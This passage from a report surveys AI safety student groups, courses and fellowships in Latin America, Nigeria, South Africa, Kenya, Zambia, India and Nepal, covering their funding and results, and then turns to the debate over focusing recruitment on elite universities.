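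### A network for the region

Several of these organisers already knew each other through LANAIS, the Latin American Network for AI Safety. Avalos and colleagues from six countries announced it in *LANAIS (Latin American Network for AI Safety) kick-off* (2025) because local efforts were often isolated and short of money. They promised a directory of people and groups, career guides for the region, occasional events and help for new organisers. According to BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event*, they took the idea from the European network, ENAIS, and 64 people attended the first online meeting.

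LANAIS lists nine board members: four from Brazil, two from Colombia and one each from Argentina, Chile and Ecuador. Two of the Brazilians, João Lucas Duim and Juan Belieni, attended Condor Camp, so part of what the camps built has continued after they ended. Gelves is also on the board, and two of the Mexican organisers are LANAIS members.

Personal connections of this kind help organisers coordinate. Before the 2026 hackathon, AI Safety México met organisers from other Latin American sites to agree on common research topics. But LANAIS does not run a shared course, unlike ENAIS, which runs one through AI Safety Collab. Such a course might suit Latin America well, because Spanish would serve most of the region and the time zones are close enough for evening calls. Brazil would need its own groups in Portuguese, and organisers would still have to translate the readings and find facilitators.

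### Whether the region lacks lasting institutions

A Brazilian researcher who surveyed AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 concluded that the region now has a route into the field, but lacks the permanent institutions and senior people to keep it going. The researcher found no university laboratory there with permanent academic posts and computing power for AI alignment research. According to the survey, the oldest local efforts began only in 2022, and most of the people they train go on to work for organisations elsewhere.

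The first half of this verdict is right, at least for Buenos Aires. A student there can take a course, learn to reproduce papers, get paid for six months of research and meet people who have found jobs. In most other cities, students still have only an online course and an occasional event.

The second half is mostly right too, although early exceptions are appearing. AISAR works through an established computer science institute, so some of its supervisors should remain at the university whatever happens to BAISH. BAISH also lists FAIR, an organisation at the same university that researches AI safety, but does not say how many people it employs or who pays them. In Brazil, researchers at the Federal University of Goiás have built an English and Portuguese test of whether AI models refuse harmful requests aimed at different minority groups. These researchers already belonged to a university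 AI centre. Existing departments that take up safety questions may provide lasting jobs sooner than student groups can create new institutions.

The survey underestimated the region's funding. It put Open Philanthropy's support for building the field at roughly $800,000, but the two Condor Camp grants alone come to about $954,000. With the grants for the Mexican fellowship and AISAR, the total is $1.42 million, though Condor Camp may have spent some of its share on other continents. About 95% of the total went to the two programmes that have closed.

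At the salary BAISH proposes, that 95% would have paid three full-time organisers for about 12 years. BAISH and Gelves are both asking donors to make that choice now. Donors could not have made it in 2023, because BAISH did not exist yet and few people in the region had the experience to fill such posts.

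## Africa: national organisations that set up campus groups

AI Safety Hub Nigeria began in 2025 as a national organisation and plans to train students to open groups at their own universities. In North America, Europe and Latin America, students usually started a club first, and a national or regional body came later, if at all. Starting with a national organisation means that, for every campus, one team can write the course, invite speakers and look for money. It can also find a replacement when a student leader graduates, though it still has to find someone on each campus to start the group.

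### Campus hubs in Nigeria

AI Safety Hub Nigeria's *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety* describes a leadership team of six and a network of campus groups called hubs. A student Hub Lead, trained by the national team, runs each hub. The hubs are meant to hold regular meetups, teach the organisation's beginners' course and help members apply to programmes abroad. Universities can also ask to host a hub. The organisation planned to start with four to six universities in the first year.

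AI Safety Hub Nigeria claims "6+" university hubs, but does not name the universities or report any hub meetings, courses or members. It describes itself as an early-stage organisation and is still raising money for its first year. The "6+" may be a target, or a count of universities where someone has expressed interest. Until the organisation names a hub that has met, there is no good reason to count any as operating.

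The beginners' course is the AI Safety Pathways Exploration Programme (APEx). According to AI Safety Hub Nigeria's *Your pathway into AI Safety starts here*, it is free, entirely online and open to Nigerian students of any subject. It takes four to five hours a week for three weeks, with an optional fourth week. In the first week, students learn what AI safety covers and what is at stake for Nigeria. In the second, they learn about the kinds of work available, from technical research to communications, and the skills each needs. In the third, they assess particular fellowships, degrees and jobs, then write a plan with their next three steps. Those who stay for the fourth week present their plans and meet people who work in the field.

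APEx therefore spends most of its time on careers, while the MIT and BlueDot courses spend most of theirs on how AI works and what could go wrong. The focus on careers may help students who have never met anyone who works in AI safety, a disadvantage that may have held back UBC's members. But one week leaves little time for the arguments themselves, and a student who finds the field appealing after APEx would still need a fuller course before applying for most of the programmes in the plan. AI Safety Hub Nigeria intends to refer its strongest participants to BlueDot and others. It also promises to tell participants if AI safety is not the best use of their abilities, which few introductory courses offer to do.

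The organisers planned a pilot for some time between April and September 2026, and were surveying students beforehand about the barriers they face. They do not seem to have published results from the pilot or the survey.

AI Safety Hub Nigeria also hopes to bring foreign bootcamps to Nigeria, including ML4Good and the more technical ARENA, so students can attend without travelling abroad. This is fairly realistic because ML4Good already runs camps on other continents, but the group has not yet raised the money for its ordinary work, let alone a camp.

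### AI Safety Nigeria, a separate organisation

AI Safety Nigeria has more activities to show so far than AI Safety Hub Nigeria, a separate group that calls itself the country's central AI safety organisation. In December 2025, AI Safety Nigeria ran the first event in Learn & Launch, a planned monthly series of training and mentoring, without outside funding. It also reports starting reading groups at two universities within two months and holding Nigeria's first AI safety summit, where the head of the government's information technology agency gave the main speech.

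These reading groups are the closest thing to a documented campus group in Nigeria, but AI Safety Nigeria does not say which universities they are at, who leads them or how many people attend. On its reading group sign-up form, the organisation invites professionals and policymakers as well as students, and asks students which school they attend. Some of this activity may therefore be one national reading group with members at several universities.

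The organisation also runs governance courses for researchers, officials and practitioners. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI in health care in Ibadan and helps run the courses, says most participants had never come across arguments about catastrophic risk from AI. A national body can reach officials more easily than a student club can. It may also find them more rewarding to teach than first-year students, and if so it will give campus groups less attention.

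AI Safety Nigeria had raised "little to no unrestricted funding" in the year before it asked for a grant, and relied on volunteers and its founders' time. Its proposed budget includes speakers' fees, light refreshments and transport fares for undergraduates. A national organisation that invites students from several universities to one event has to get them there, while clubs at UBC and MIT had members already on campus and spent their money on dinner.

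Many of the people involved still come from effective altruism. Two of the three leaders listed by AI Safety Nigeria also have roles in effective altruism groups. Motiloluwa Oriowo is a community builder for Effective Altruism Nigeria, and Tandokazi Siphe Xozwa manages a fellowship for its South African counterpart.

### How South Africa's organisation grew

Of the African countries described here, South Africa has the best-established AI safety organisation, and it has student roots. In 2023 the effective altruism society at the University of Cape Town (UCT) organised a workshop at IndabaX South Africa, a national machine-learning conference. The programme, Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* (2023), lists talks on African AI safety work, on governance and on technical research. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped pay for the workshop.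 Holding it at an existing conference gave the students an audience that already understood machine learning, which a new club would have struggled to attract.

Benjamin Sturgeon, who gave the technical talk, was then an independent researcher living on a grant. He and Leo Hyams later ran courses as AI Safety Cape Town, which had a small Open Philanthropy grant. After one course had finished, the group sought money to pay its facilitators $220 each. Hyams and Sturgeon now lead AI Safety South Africa.

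AI Safety South Africa had greatly expanded its teaching by mid-2025. It took applications for two 12-week courses starting on June 30, one on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and one on governance. Students could attend online or in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg or Pretoria. A ten-week course on the economic effects of AI ran online and in Cape Town only (AI Safety South Africa, 2025). The organisation could therefore offer in-person teaching near several of the country's main universities before each had its own club.

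According to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising page on Manifund, two of AI Safety South Africa's earlier courses had more than 100 participants each. The organisation does not say how many finished. By comparison, Georgia Tech's group, one of the largest in the United States, takes about 70 students a semester. Hyams reports supporting at least ten people in major decisions to move into AI safety, including a software engineer now at BlueDot. If all ten had taken those two courses, they would be about 5% of the participants, but some probably found the organisation in other ways.

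After Condor Camp's week-long camp in South Africa in November 2024, four participants founded a group at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and two founded one at Stellenbosch. In their results on Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa* page, the organisers call these the first university AI safety groups, presumably in the country. A quarter of the 24 campers became founders, a far higher share than any introductory course in Europe or North America has reported. Seven months later AI Safety South Africa was teaching in both cities, so the new groups had somewhere to send beginners. Neither group has left much of a public record since.

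AI Safety South Africa has kept up its own ties with Stellenbosch University, holding a research workshop there in March 2026 with the university's Policy Innovation Lab, which works on digital government and AI policy. It also advertised a Cape Town site for Apart Research's 2026 hackathon on its event page, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*.

### A research fellowship in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa's largest project is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which brought researchers to Cape Town for three months from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people, and of what goes wrong when many of them interact. The University of Cape Town provided a base, and the Cooperative AI Foundation provided money and mentors.

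More than 1,000 people applied to the fellowship, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten were accepted, a far smaller share than SPAR accepts. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) invited applications from people at any stage, including outstanding undergraduates, but very few students finishing a beginners' course could expect to compete with so many applicants.

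The fellowship was also designed to be international. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so at most four were African. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors, all of whom work at institutions outside Africa, though research managers in Cape Town guided the fellows day to day. The topics largely reflected the Foundation's interests, and people disagree about whether African groups should follow research agendas from abroad.

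The fellows presented posters and prototypes. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can draw out people's opinions and represent them faithfully in a discussion with other agents. Omer Abead designed a test of whether agents know when it is appropriate to share private information. Akash Kundu worked on the theory of when agents cooperate because they recognise that they are alike. More than 80 guests came to a closing event at UCT. It is too early to know how many fellows will stay in the field or in Cape Town.

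Each place cost about $20,500, or roughly $205,000 for ten. Stipends took 46% of this, housing 10% and travel 5%. The listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives the stipend as $3,000 a month. This is five times what AISAR pays its scholars in Buenos Aires, but they work half time, and most of the Cape Town fellows had to leave home. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows but had money for only six in autumn 2025. They found enough for another four before the fellowship started.

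They gave two reasons for choosing Cape Town that would apply to few other African cities. It is cheaper than London or San Francisco and has a high quality of life, and researchers can work there if strict visa rules keep them out of Britain or the United States. The second reason matters particularly to African students, who may win a place on a programme in London or Berkeley but be unable to get a visa.

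AI Safety South Africa has far more funding than the Nigerian groups. Besides the fellowship money, Manifund lists $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for the organisation's general work and $134,000 from the British government's AI Security Institute for research on how to test AI systems. Sturgeon and Hyams had been running workshops and small courses for some time before most of these grants. Other groups would take a long time to do the same, because it is very hard for a new group without money to build the record that donors want.

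### ILINA, a research route in Kenya

The ILINA Program in Nairobi prepares students and graduates for research and does not run campus clubs. It started in 2022 and covered several subjects at first. ILINA Program (2024) advertised a 12-week seminar on animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and biotechnology. Undergraduates could attend in Nairobi or online from anywhere in Africa, and recent graduates could apply for a fellowship instead. Fellows took the same seminar, then worked at least 20 hours a week on a research project from September to November, with a mentor and $3,500.

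The seminar resembles the first stage of a student group's programme, and the fellowship resembles a paid version of SPAR. Together they let someone who enjoys the reading go straight on to research with people they already know, which few student groups can offer. By 2024 former ILINA participants had gone on to programmes including GovAI's research fellowship in Britain and the AI Futures Fellowship (apparently the one in Mexico City), though ILINA did not say how many.

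The fellowship has since become more specialised. The listing *Junior Research Fellowship* describes a 2026 round with a governance track and a technical research track, the latter requiring Python. Weekly seminars ran from April to June and projects from August to November, mostly online with occasional meetings in person. Applicants needed to have a degree or be about to finish one. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists African AI policy first among seven preferred subjects. It suggests turning test results and data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for their governments, which fellows could do at least as well from Nairobi or Accra as from Oxford.

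Fellows in 2026 received a much larger stipend, $5,000, but for longer projects. At the minimum hours, excluding seminars, both stipends come to roughly $14 an hour. In ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the organisers ask donors for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere, and to send fellows to conferences. That would be $3,000 for each month of the project, the same as in Cape Town. They were $79,950 short of their goal, more than six of the proposed stipends.

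### A first meetup in Lusaka

AI Safety Zambia is newer and smaller. It held its first meetup in the capital, Lusaka, on June 28, 2026 (AI Safety Zambia, 2026). The two founders ran the meetup as part of Pie & AI, an international series of community events connected with the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. One of them, Lloyd Situmbeko, is a local ambassador for Pie & AI. The series gave them a ready-made format and a name that people interested in AI might recognise.

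Situmbeko explained how neural networks learn and why language models can produce convincing falsehoods. The other founder then introduced alignment, testing and governance, and argued that Africans should have more influence over systems built elsewhere. Students, software developers, teachers and artists attended. A graphic designer worried that beginners would rely on AI before learning their craft, and a teacher worried that students would stop thinking for themselves.

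The participants suggested further workshops on writing prompts, checking AI's answers and using AI responsibly. These would be useful to almost anyone, and probably easier to fill than a course on catastrophic risk. They could also lead members to disagree about the group's purpose, as happened at UBC. AI Safety Zambia has not reported opening any campus groups, and for now keeps in touch with new people through WhatsApp.

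### How many people do this work

In March 2026 Oladimeji wrote on an effective altruism forum that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands", and that most of them do it alongside other jobs and with almost no funding. Taken literally, that count is too low. AI Safety South Africa's fellowship pages name six staff or leaders, AI Safety Nigeria lists three and AI Safety Zambia has two founders, which makes eleven without counting AI Safety Hub Nigeria, ILINA or any researchers. The estimate could easily be right if Oladimeji meant people who are paid to do the work full time.

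A reader replied with a list of existing work, including ILINA, a new centre led by Sumaya Nur Adan and an African hub for AI safety research at UCT. The university had opened the hub with a policy organisation in September 2025 (Julius, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, 2025). Oladimeji agreed that more was happening than outsiders could see, and concluded that the main problem was the work's low visibility in the wider AI safety community.

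Even within Africa, organisers don't always know about each other's work. Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, had not heard of Adan's centre. AI Safety Nigeria is still trying to find out who works on the subject in its own country, so it asks guests about their role when they register for its *Community Hangout*, an evening of board games and discussion. A directory like the ones ENAIS and LANAIS started with would cost little and might stop two Nigerian organisations from writing the same course.

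Language is a barrier that better publicity would not remove. Hadiya Usman, who works for a vaccination charity in northern Nigeria, tried to translate an AI safety leaflet for schools into Hausa, which has more than 60 million native speakers. In *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety* (Usman, 2026), she describes needing a whole sentence to translate "deepfake" and finding no equivalent for "prompt" in its technical sense. Nigerian universities teach in English, so a campus group can use foreign reading lists as they are. But its members would have the same difficulty as Usman when they tried to explain the subject at a school in Gombe or Kano.

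## India and Nepal: campus fellowships and national online programmes

Most public records of student AI safety programmes in India are announcements of plans, and they seldom include attendance figures or what participants did afterwards. The earliest well-described plan was for an August 2023 course at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, one of the country's most selective universities.

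### Three groups at IIT Delhi

AISCF IIT Delhi's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* (2023) invited any student at the institute to apply for eight weeks of free, in-person discussions. The organisers, who gave only their first names, were Aryan, Shivam and Tanish. They used a shortened version of BlueDot's syllabus, and BlueDot advised them and hosted their application page.

The organisers planned to take 24 to 30 students and divide them into three groups, one for students who had done machine learning research, one for those who knew the basics, and one for those with little or no experience. Each group had its own readings. The split kept first-year and doctoral students apart, but it needed facilitators for all three levels. The organisers promised AI safety researchers, as well as online guest lectures by academics from universities such as Berkeley and Stanford.

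The course was demanding for beginners. Students were expected to read for three to four hours a week, compared with two in BlueDot's original course, and nearly all the topics were technical. The course covered governance only in the last week, alongside careers and a theoretical branch of alignment research.

Nobody seems to have published how many students enrolled or finished. The organisers' site, AISCF IIT Delhi (2023), gave a start date three days later than the one on BlueDot's page. It also said that people could still apply after the deadline, with no guarantee of being considered, so some places may have been empty shortly before the course began.

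There was also a reading group at IIT Delhi, though it is not clear whether it was connected with the fellowship. Its host, Basil Labib, had students read a paper silently for 45 minutes and then discuss it for another 45, a format that needs little preparation. The event site Luma shows that four people went to Labib's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #2* and eight to *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #3*. Neither listing has a date, but one of the papers on offer at the second meetup came out in July 2023, so it took place then or later.

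Even these small numbers may be too high. Luma lists 81 people at Pandey, Agarwal and Aditya's *AI safety mixer (AI Impact Summit, India)*, held in New Delhi in February 2026, but only 30 to 40 came. There is no record of a fourth reading meetup or a second fellowship, so it is doubtful that a lasting group followed at IIT Delhi.

### Rank inside India, and groups at other colleges

An AI safety group that starts at an IIT is starting at one of India's elite universities, just as early groups started at Harvard and Stanford. More than a million people a year take the first of two entrance exams for the IITs, which have fewer than 20,000 undergraduate places between them. The IITs are prestigious among AI safety organisers too. Axiom Futures, an Indian training organisation, introduces one of its research managers as a graduate of "India's premier technical institute", IIT Bombay.

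An organiser who wants people ready for technical research soon has good reason to start at IIT Delhi. But most Indian students who could contribute attend other colleges, and a club open only to IIT Delhi students doesn't help them.

Some activity has begun elsewhere, mostly through effective altruism. According to EA IIIT Delhi, its founder, Prabhat Soni, organised India's first effective altruism fellowship at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology (IIIT Delhi), which is not one of the IITs. Aditya Raj founded a club at the National Institute of Technology (NIT) in Agartala, in the far north-east of India. The club ran two introductory courses on effective altruism for 20 people each, and a book club with 10 to 15 active members lasted three years. The NITs generally rank below the IITs, but they select undergraduates using the first of the two exams the IITs use, so a group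 in Agartala reaches only a slightly wider range of students.

Neither club has left a public record of a separate AI safety group. Newer activity has tended to serve cities instead of campuses. Bangalore (officially Bengaluru) has reading groups, and in 2026 Acharya used *SAGA* to announce a group in Ahmedabad for researchers, company founders, investors and people in policy. Apart Research's hackathon that June included sites in New Delhi and Bangalore. Students can join such groups if they live nearby, but a student in Agartala is about 2,000 kilometres from Bangalore.

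### A paid summer in Bangalore

Axiom Futures tried to reach people across India by bringing a small group to Bangalore for a two-month, full-time pilot fellowship, launched in June 2024. Advanced students and working professionals could apply to do a research project with a mentor from an established AI safety organisation. The programme offered fellows a stipend, housing, office space and a funded week in London.

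Paying for housing mattered in a country this large because it let students from distant colleges take part without help from family. Fellows could also meet people who already had jobs in the field, an opportunity UBC's group could not offer. Taufeeque, the research manager from IIT Bombay, had graduated only two years earlier and was also an engineer at FAR AI, an American research organisation.

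The fellowship could take only a few people, and Axiom Futures does not say how many it took, what it paid them or what they did afterwards. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its cost with that of Condor Camp or the fellowship in Cape Town.

Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024) invited students and young professionals to take an online course lasting eight to ten weeks between June and August 2024. Participants would study a module each week and discuss it in a seminar, and some would go on to a project. The course was mainly for Indians at home and abroad, and it welcomed people from law, economics and public policy as well as the sciences. School pupils could also apply if they gave evidence of their interest.

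The beginners' course and the first research fellowship started in the same month, so nobody could have finished the course as preparation for that fellowship. Axiom Futures does not appear to have published results for the course.

### AI Safety India's free course

A year later, AI Safety India, a group of volunteers, offered a course with no stipend, housing or travel. *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)* (2025) advertised ten weeks of free online study from June 1, 2025. Participants would meet in groups of five to ten for eight weeks, then spend two weeks on a project. Applicants did not need to know anything about AI safety, though some Python would help with the project. People anywhere in the world could apply.

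The course's main attraction was its practical work. AI Safety India adapted the AI Safety Atlas textbook and added coding exercises and small projects each week, which made the course much longer than most beginners' courses. Participants would spend six to ten hours a week on it, or 60 to 100 hours in total, compared with 25 for BlueDot's main introductory course.

Raj, who founded the Agartala club, directed the programme. He had taken several BlueDot courses and one from AI Safety Hungary, then led discussions for AI Safety Collab. He is one of the few people documented as going from online participant to facilitator to founder, although he was already an experienced organiser. AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, a funding request on the site Manifund, named NIT Agartala and Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj University, a private university near Mumbai, as partners. If the universities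 advertised the course, it could reach students whom a club at IIT Delhi would not.

AI Safety India asked for at least $6,710, or about $67 for each of the 100 participants it hoped to train, but raised nothing. Paying facilitators and organisers would have brought the total to $34,210. The smaller budget was mostly for software, including $3,000 for two similar video-calling services and $2,000 for automatic transcripts. AI Safety Collab had needed little more than a Zoom subscription, so the course could probably have run on far less. BlueDot's rapid grants, an obvious alternative for a small sum, are not available in India.

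AI Safety India said in its request that it had already found good participants and experienced facilitators, which suggests the course was likely to go ahead with volunteers. It does not appear to have published how many people enrolled, how many finished or what they did next. If it retained people at the same rate as AI Safety Collab's German rounds, about 55 of every 100 people who started would finish, though AI Safety India's longer hours would probably lower that number.

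The ten weeks were meant to be the first of three phases. Promising graduates would then attend an in-person research fellowship in India and, after that, write papers for publication. There is no public sign that either later phase has begun, so graduates would have had to look for their next step elsewhere, as BlueDot's graduates do.

Meeting in person in India can be inexpensive. *Reflections from Ooty Retreat 2.0* describes a week in the hills of southern India in June 2025, when 15 people discussed how humans might gradually lose influence to AI and tried out current models. Food and lodging cost about $35 per person. A student group with no grant could perhaps afford a similar retreat if members paid for their own travel.

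### What professors and the New Delhi summit offered

There is better evidence of regular teaching by Indian professors than by Indian student groups. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists three hours of classes a week on the safety and alignment of language models. The syllabus covers the basics of how these models work, attacks on them, interpretability and ways of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru taught a course on responsible and safe AI at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. Open Philanthropy's *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course* records a $7,000 grant for it.

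The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, in Chennai, has also helped teach such courses. CeRAI's *Safe AI* lists an introductory course with the Hyderabad institute and a summer school with the Indian branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Enrolment figures for these courses are hard to find.

A professor's course comes with a room and a teacher, which student clubs usually have to find for themselves, and it doesn't end when a student founder graduates. An expert also chooses the syllabus, which addresses one of the complaints about the early clubs. But students may take the course for the credits or the technical skills, and somebody still has to help those who want to continue.

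CeRAI has put much of its other effort into policy. In December 2025 it held an official event at IIT Madras to prepare for the AI Impact Summit, the international meeting India hosted in New Delhi the following February. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) lists speakers from government, technology companies, universities and civil society, but no student groups. One topic was a shared collection of safety tests and tools for poorer countries. Students could use such a collection for projects, but it would not help them start a club.

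The summit did little directly for student groups. Entry was free and open to anyone, but safety was not a formal track. AI Safety Connect, a smaller event held alongside it, was mainly for policymakers, researchers and people from industry. The informal mixer was the most useful part for meeting others in the field. Its organisers paid for it themselves and put 15 to 20 people on a waiting list because the venue was too small. They asked for evidence of interest in AI safety, so it was not really for beginners.

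A WhatsApp group for the summit grew to about 180 members. Many people working on AI safety in India had not known about each other, as Oladimeji had found in Nigeria, so the chat may be more useful to future campus organisers than the sessions were. It could, for example, help a student in Agartala find a speaker or mentor. No student group has yet publicly said that it started because of the summit.

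### A costed plan in Kathmandu

Nepal has a much smaller AI safety community than India, but its organisers have published a more detailed account of demand. The community held its first public meeting in August 2025. ICT Frame's *First AI Safety Meet-Up Nepal* (2025) reports that more than 60 technology leaders, students and others attended the meeting, which BlueDot organised with ainnovators, a local group that promotes the use of AI. A former government secretary spoke about AI policy.

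A separate group, AI Safety Nepal (2026), held its opening event in Kathmandu the following May, with a talk by Manon Kempermann of Safe AI Germany and small-group discussions. A company provided an office for the day. More than 70 people applied within a week, and the organisers chose 50. Over 85% said they were interested in a longer course. UBC's group attracted about as much initial interest, though expressing interest takes much less commitment than attending every week.

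AI Safety Nepal then planned a five-week, in-person fellowship for students and professionals. Participants would discuss the AI Safety Atlas in groups of five led by researchers and engineers, hear a few guest speakers and finish with a technical or policy project. The organisers would support the best three to five projects with mentoring and computing power for another three months.

The fellowship would cost $5,527 and the mentoring $5,500. With 25 participants, the fellowship would cost about $220 per person, while the mentoring would cost between $1,100 and $1,833 per project, so half the budget would go to a small minority of participants. This is reasonable if the fellowship is good at identifying people who will carry on, since beginners' projects elsewhere have often stopped for lack of help. A donor could also fund the fellowship first, then decide whether any project deserves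 more.

The team looks stronger than most new student clubs. Its five leaders work in research, engineering or communications, so the group is unlikely to lose them all at once to graduation. Three have taken BlueDot courses, and the founder, Yunika Bajracharya, is also a research fellow with AI Safety Saarland in Germany. Tzu Kit Chan, who advises the AI Safety Seeding Initiative in the United States, had mentored her for six hours by the summer. But the group has no university support, so it cannot count on a free classroom or a departmental newsletter.

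The group's Manifund request had no pledges in July 2026 and was $8,118 short of its goal in November. If the goal is the full $11,027, donors had pledged about $2,900, just over half the cost of the five-week course. Manifund returns pledges when a project does not reach its minimum. There is no public sign that the fellowship has run. A BlueDot rapid grant could cover the whole plan if Nepal is eligible, and BlueDot already knows three of the people who would apply.

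## Top universities or many universities?

Money, mentors and experienced organisers are scarce, so supporters of student groups have to choose between helping a few campuses a lot and helping many a little. Effective altruism organisations argued about this for years, mostly about their own student clubs. AI safety organisers now use the same arguments, with little new evidence.

### Why supporters concentrate on a few campuses

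The case for concentrating on top universities rests on the belief that people differ enormously in what they achieve. If one recruit in a hundred does more good than the other 99 together, finding that person matters far more than having a large group. *On Elitism in EA*, a post on when selective recruitment helps and when it doesn't, puts the gap between the median person and the most talented at several orders of magnitude. Its evidence is a short list of successful founders and companies with elite origins. One of those founders, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud, so a few people may also do most of the harm.

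Selective universities have already done some of the work of finding talented people. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) listed "high concentrations of pre-screened talent" among its reasons for working with students. The grantmaker Claire Zabel thought top universities might be the best of all places to recruit, because they bring together many gifted people at the age when they choose their values and careers.

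Prestige may also give graduates influence that their ability alone would not. Smarick (2025) describes two American studies. Jonathan Wai and colleagues found that a tiny number of universities produce a large share of the country's most influential people, from senators to Nobel laureates. Raj Chetty and colleagues found that attending one of 12 "Ivy-plus" universities itself raises a student's chance of reaching an elite position. This is a good reason to favour those universities when looking for future government advisers, but it matters less when looking for researchers to study how neural networks work internally.

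### CEA's focus universities

In 2021 CEA limited its grants for paid university organisers to 17 "focus universities". Thirteen were American, three were British and one was the University of Hong Kong. CEA chose them mainly for their record of producing Nobel laureates, politicians, major philanthropists and other very influential graduates. It also gave some weight to rankings, to regions with fast-growing global influence, and to the quality of the existing club.

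The list was short partly because hiring an organiser took a lot of staff time and CEA wanted to try out intensive support on a few groups first. Groups elsewhere could still get money for books and events, and could apply to a separate fund for salaries.

That autumn CEA launched a more ambitious programme, hiring full-time organisers called Campus Specialists for two years or more. CEA's *A huge opportunity for impact* set a goal of at least a dozen universities with an office and paid staff by 2024. Each university would help at least eight people a year begin careers on the world's most important problems. CEA calculated that ten such people would be worth about $80 million, before allowing for what they would have done anyway. It assumed that each person would create an extra $2 million of value a year for 40 years. Four community builders who reviewed the case in 2022 objected that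 such figures were mostly guesses. They also suspected that clubs are better at finding enthusiastic people than capable ones.

CEA ended the programme in 2022. Its staff had been trying to serve new clubs, established clubs at focus universities, and city and national groups all at once. They thought they had served the focus universities least well. Full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's support 4.2 out of 7 on average, and help from other organisations 5.1. CEA also worried that its presence was discouraging others from experimenting. It referred organisers who wanted funding to Open Philanthropy, whose new fellowship accepted people from any university.

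CEA attributed the closure to organisational focus and said it was "not a signal about impact". In October 2024 it returned to the idea, announcing extra support for groups at ten top universities, all of which had been on the 2021 list. By June 2027 it wants each of them to have at least eight new people a year taking significant action and at least 50 students finishing an introductory course. CEA also continued to support groups on other campuses, and its general programme worked with 189 organisers in 34 countries in 2024.

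The closure is therefore poor evidence against focusing on top universities, but the policy's results are not good evidence for it either. CEA staff said at the time that they were comparing their university programmes by the number of highly engaged people each produced per staff member. They do not appear to have published the comparison, which would have settled much of the argument.

Clubs at famous universities can fail too. Stanford's effective altruism club collapsed in 2016 when its members graduated, and had only one active member for a few years. Penn was one of the ten universities in the 2024 programme, but its effective altruism club had reportedly stopped that spring. If so, the programme's extra support did not restart it.

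### What carries over to AI safety

Open Philanthropy moved effective altruism groups to CEA but kept AI safety groups itself, then passed most of those to Kairos, so CEA's list does not decide which AI safety groups get money. But both kinds of group are short of organisers, and supporters of both must choose between large campuses and selective ones.

CEA's way of choosing universities works less well for AI safety clubs. An effective altruism club might hope to recruit a future philanthropist or senator, while an AI safety club mostly wants people who can do technical or policy work. Strength in computer science should therefore count for more, and a university's Nobel laureates and politicians for less. One reader of the 2021 list suggested Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Johns Hopkins and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), partly because they are strong in AI. Another reader,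 from Germany, pointed out that a university can be excellent at computer science and mediocre at everything else.

AI safety is probably also easier to advertise on an ordinary campus than effective altruism, because an AI safety club can start with the computer science mailing list, while an effective altruism club has no obvious department to contact.

### A count of students and a failed club in Mississippi

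*Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?* (Lemien, 2022), a rough post written in half an hour, is the best-known challenge to concentrating on elite universities. Lemien counted about 63,000 undergraduates at the eight Ivy League universities and about 287,000 at the eight largest universities in the American top 50, which include Ohio State, Purdue, Wisconsin–Madison and UCLA. Eight clubs at the large universities would have over four times as many students to draw on.

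Lemien accepted that the average Harvard student has higher test scores and better connections than the average Ohio State student. But he guessed that Ohio State, with 46,000 undergraduates, has more students who are both able enough and interested than Harvard, with 5,000. He proposed a modest change. If 80% of support went to the Ivy League, perhaps that should fall to 60%, and somebody should try a few clubs at large universities for a couple of years.

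Noahpinion's *Who cares about the Ivy League* estimates that the Ivy League, Stanford, Duke, MIT and Caltech together have about 100,000 undergraduates. The United States has 22 million, so fewer than one in 200 attend these universities.

The most detailed reply to Lemien came from Marcel D, who had started an effective altruism club at the University of Mississippi, a school with roughly 20,000 undergraduates. Marcel put up flyers, ran a stall, posted in group chats, spoke to classes totalling 150 to 200 students, got faculty to email their departments, and bought pizza with university money. He also wrote an unrelated article for a student publication in exchange for its editor's promise to come to a meeting. The debate club supplied about half of the regulars. After a semester of working about five to ten hours a week, Marcel had no co-organiser, and attendance did not last into the second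 semester.

From this and what he had heard about the Ivy League, Marcel guessed that interested students are 5 to 20 times as common at elite universities as at most middle-ranking ones. He also argued that a club at a university five times as large will not reach five times as many people, because it competes with more organisations and its founders don't have five times as many friends.

One failed club is weak evidence, as Marcel acknowledged. His intended co-organiser dropped out, the pandemic began during the club's second semester, and he had not heard of the fellowship format that most successful clubs use. Mississippi is not the kind of university Lemien had in mind, and Marcel agreed that some selective universities with more than 30,000 undergraduates were probably worth trying. Two on Lemien's list, Purdue and Wisconsin–Madison, now have active AI safety groups.

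### Working out the sum

Lemien and Marcel disagree about different parts of the same sum:

members = students × share reached × share interested

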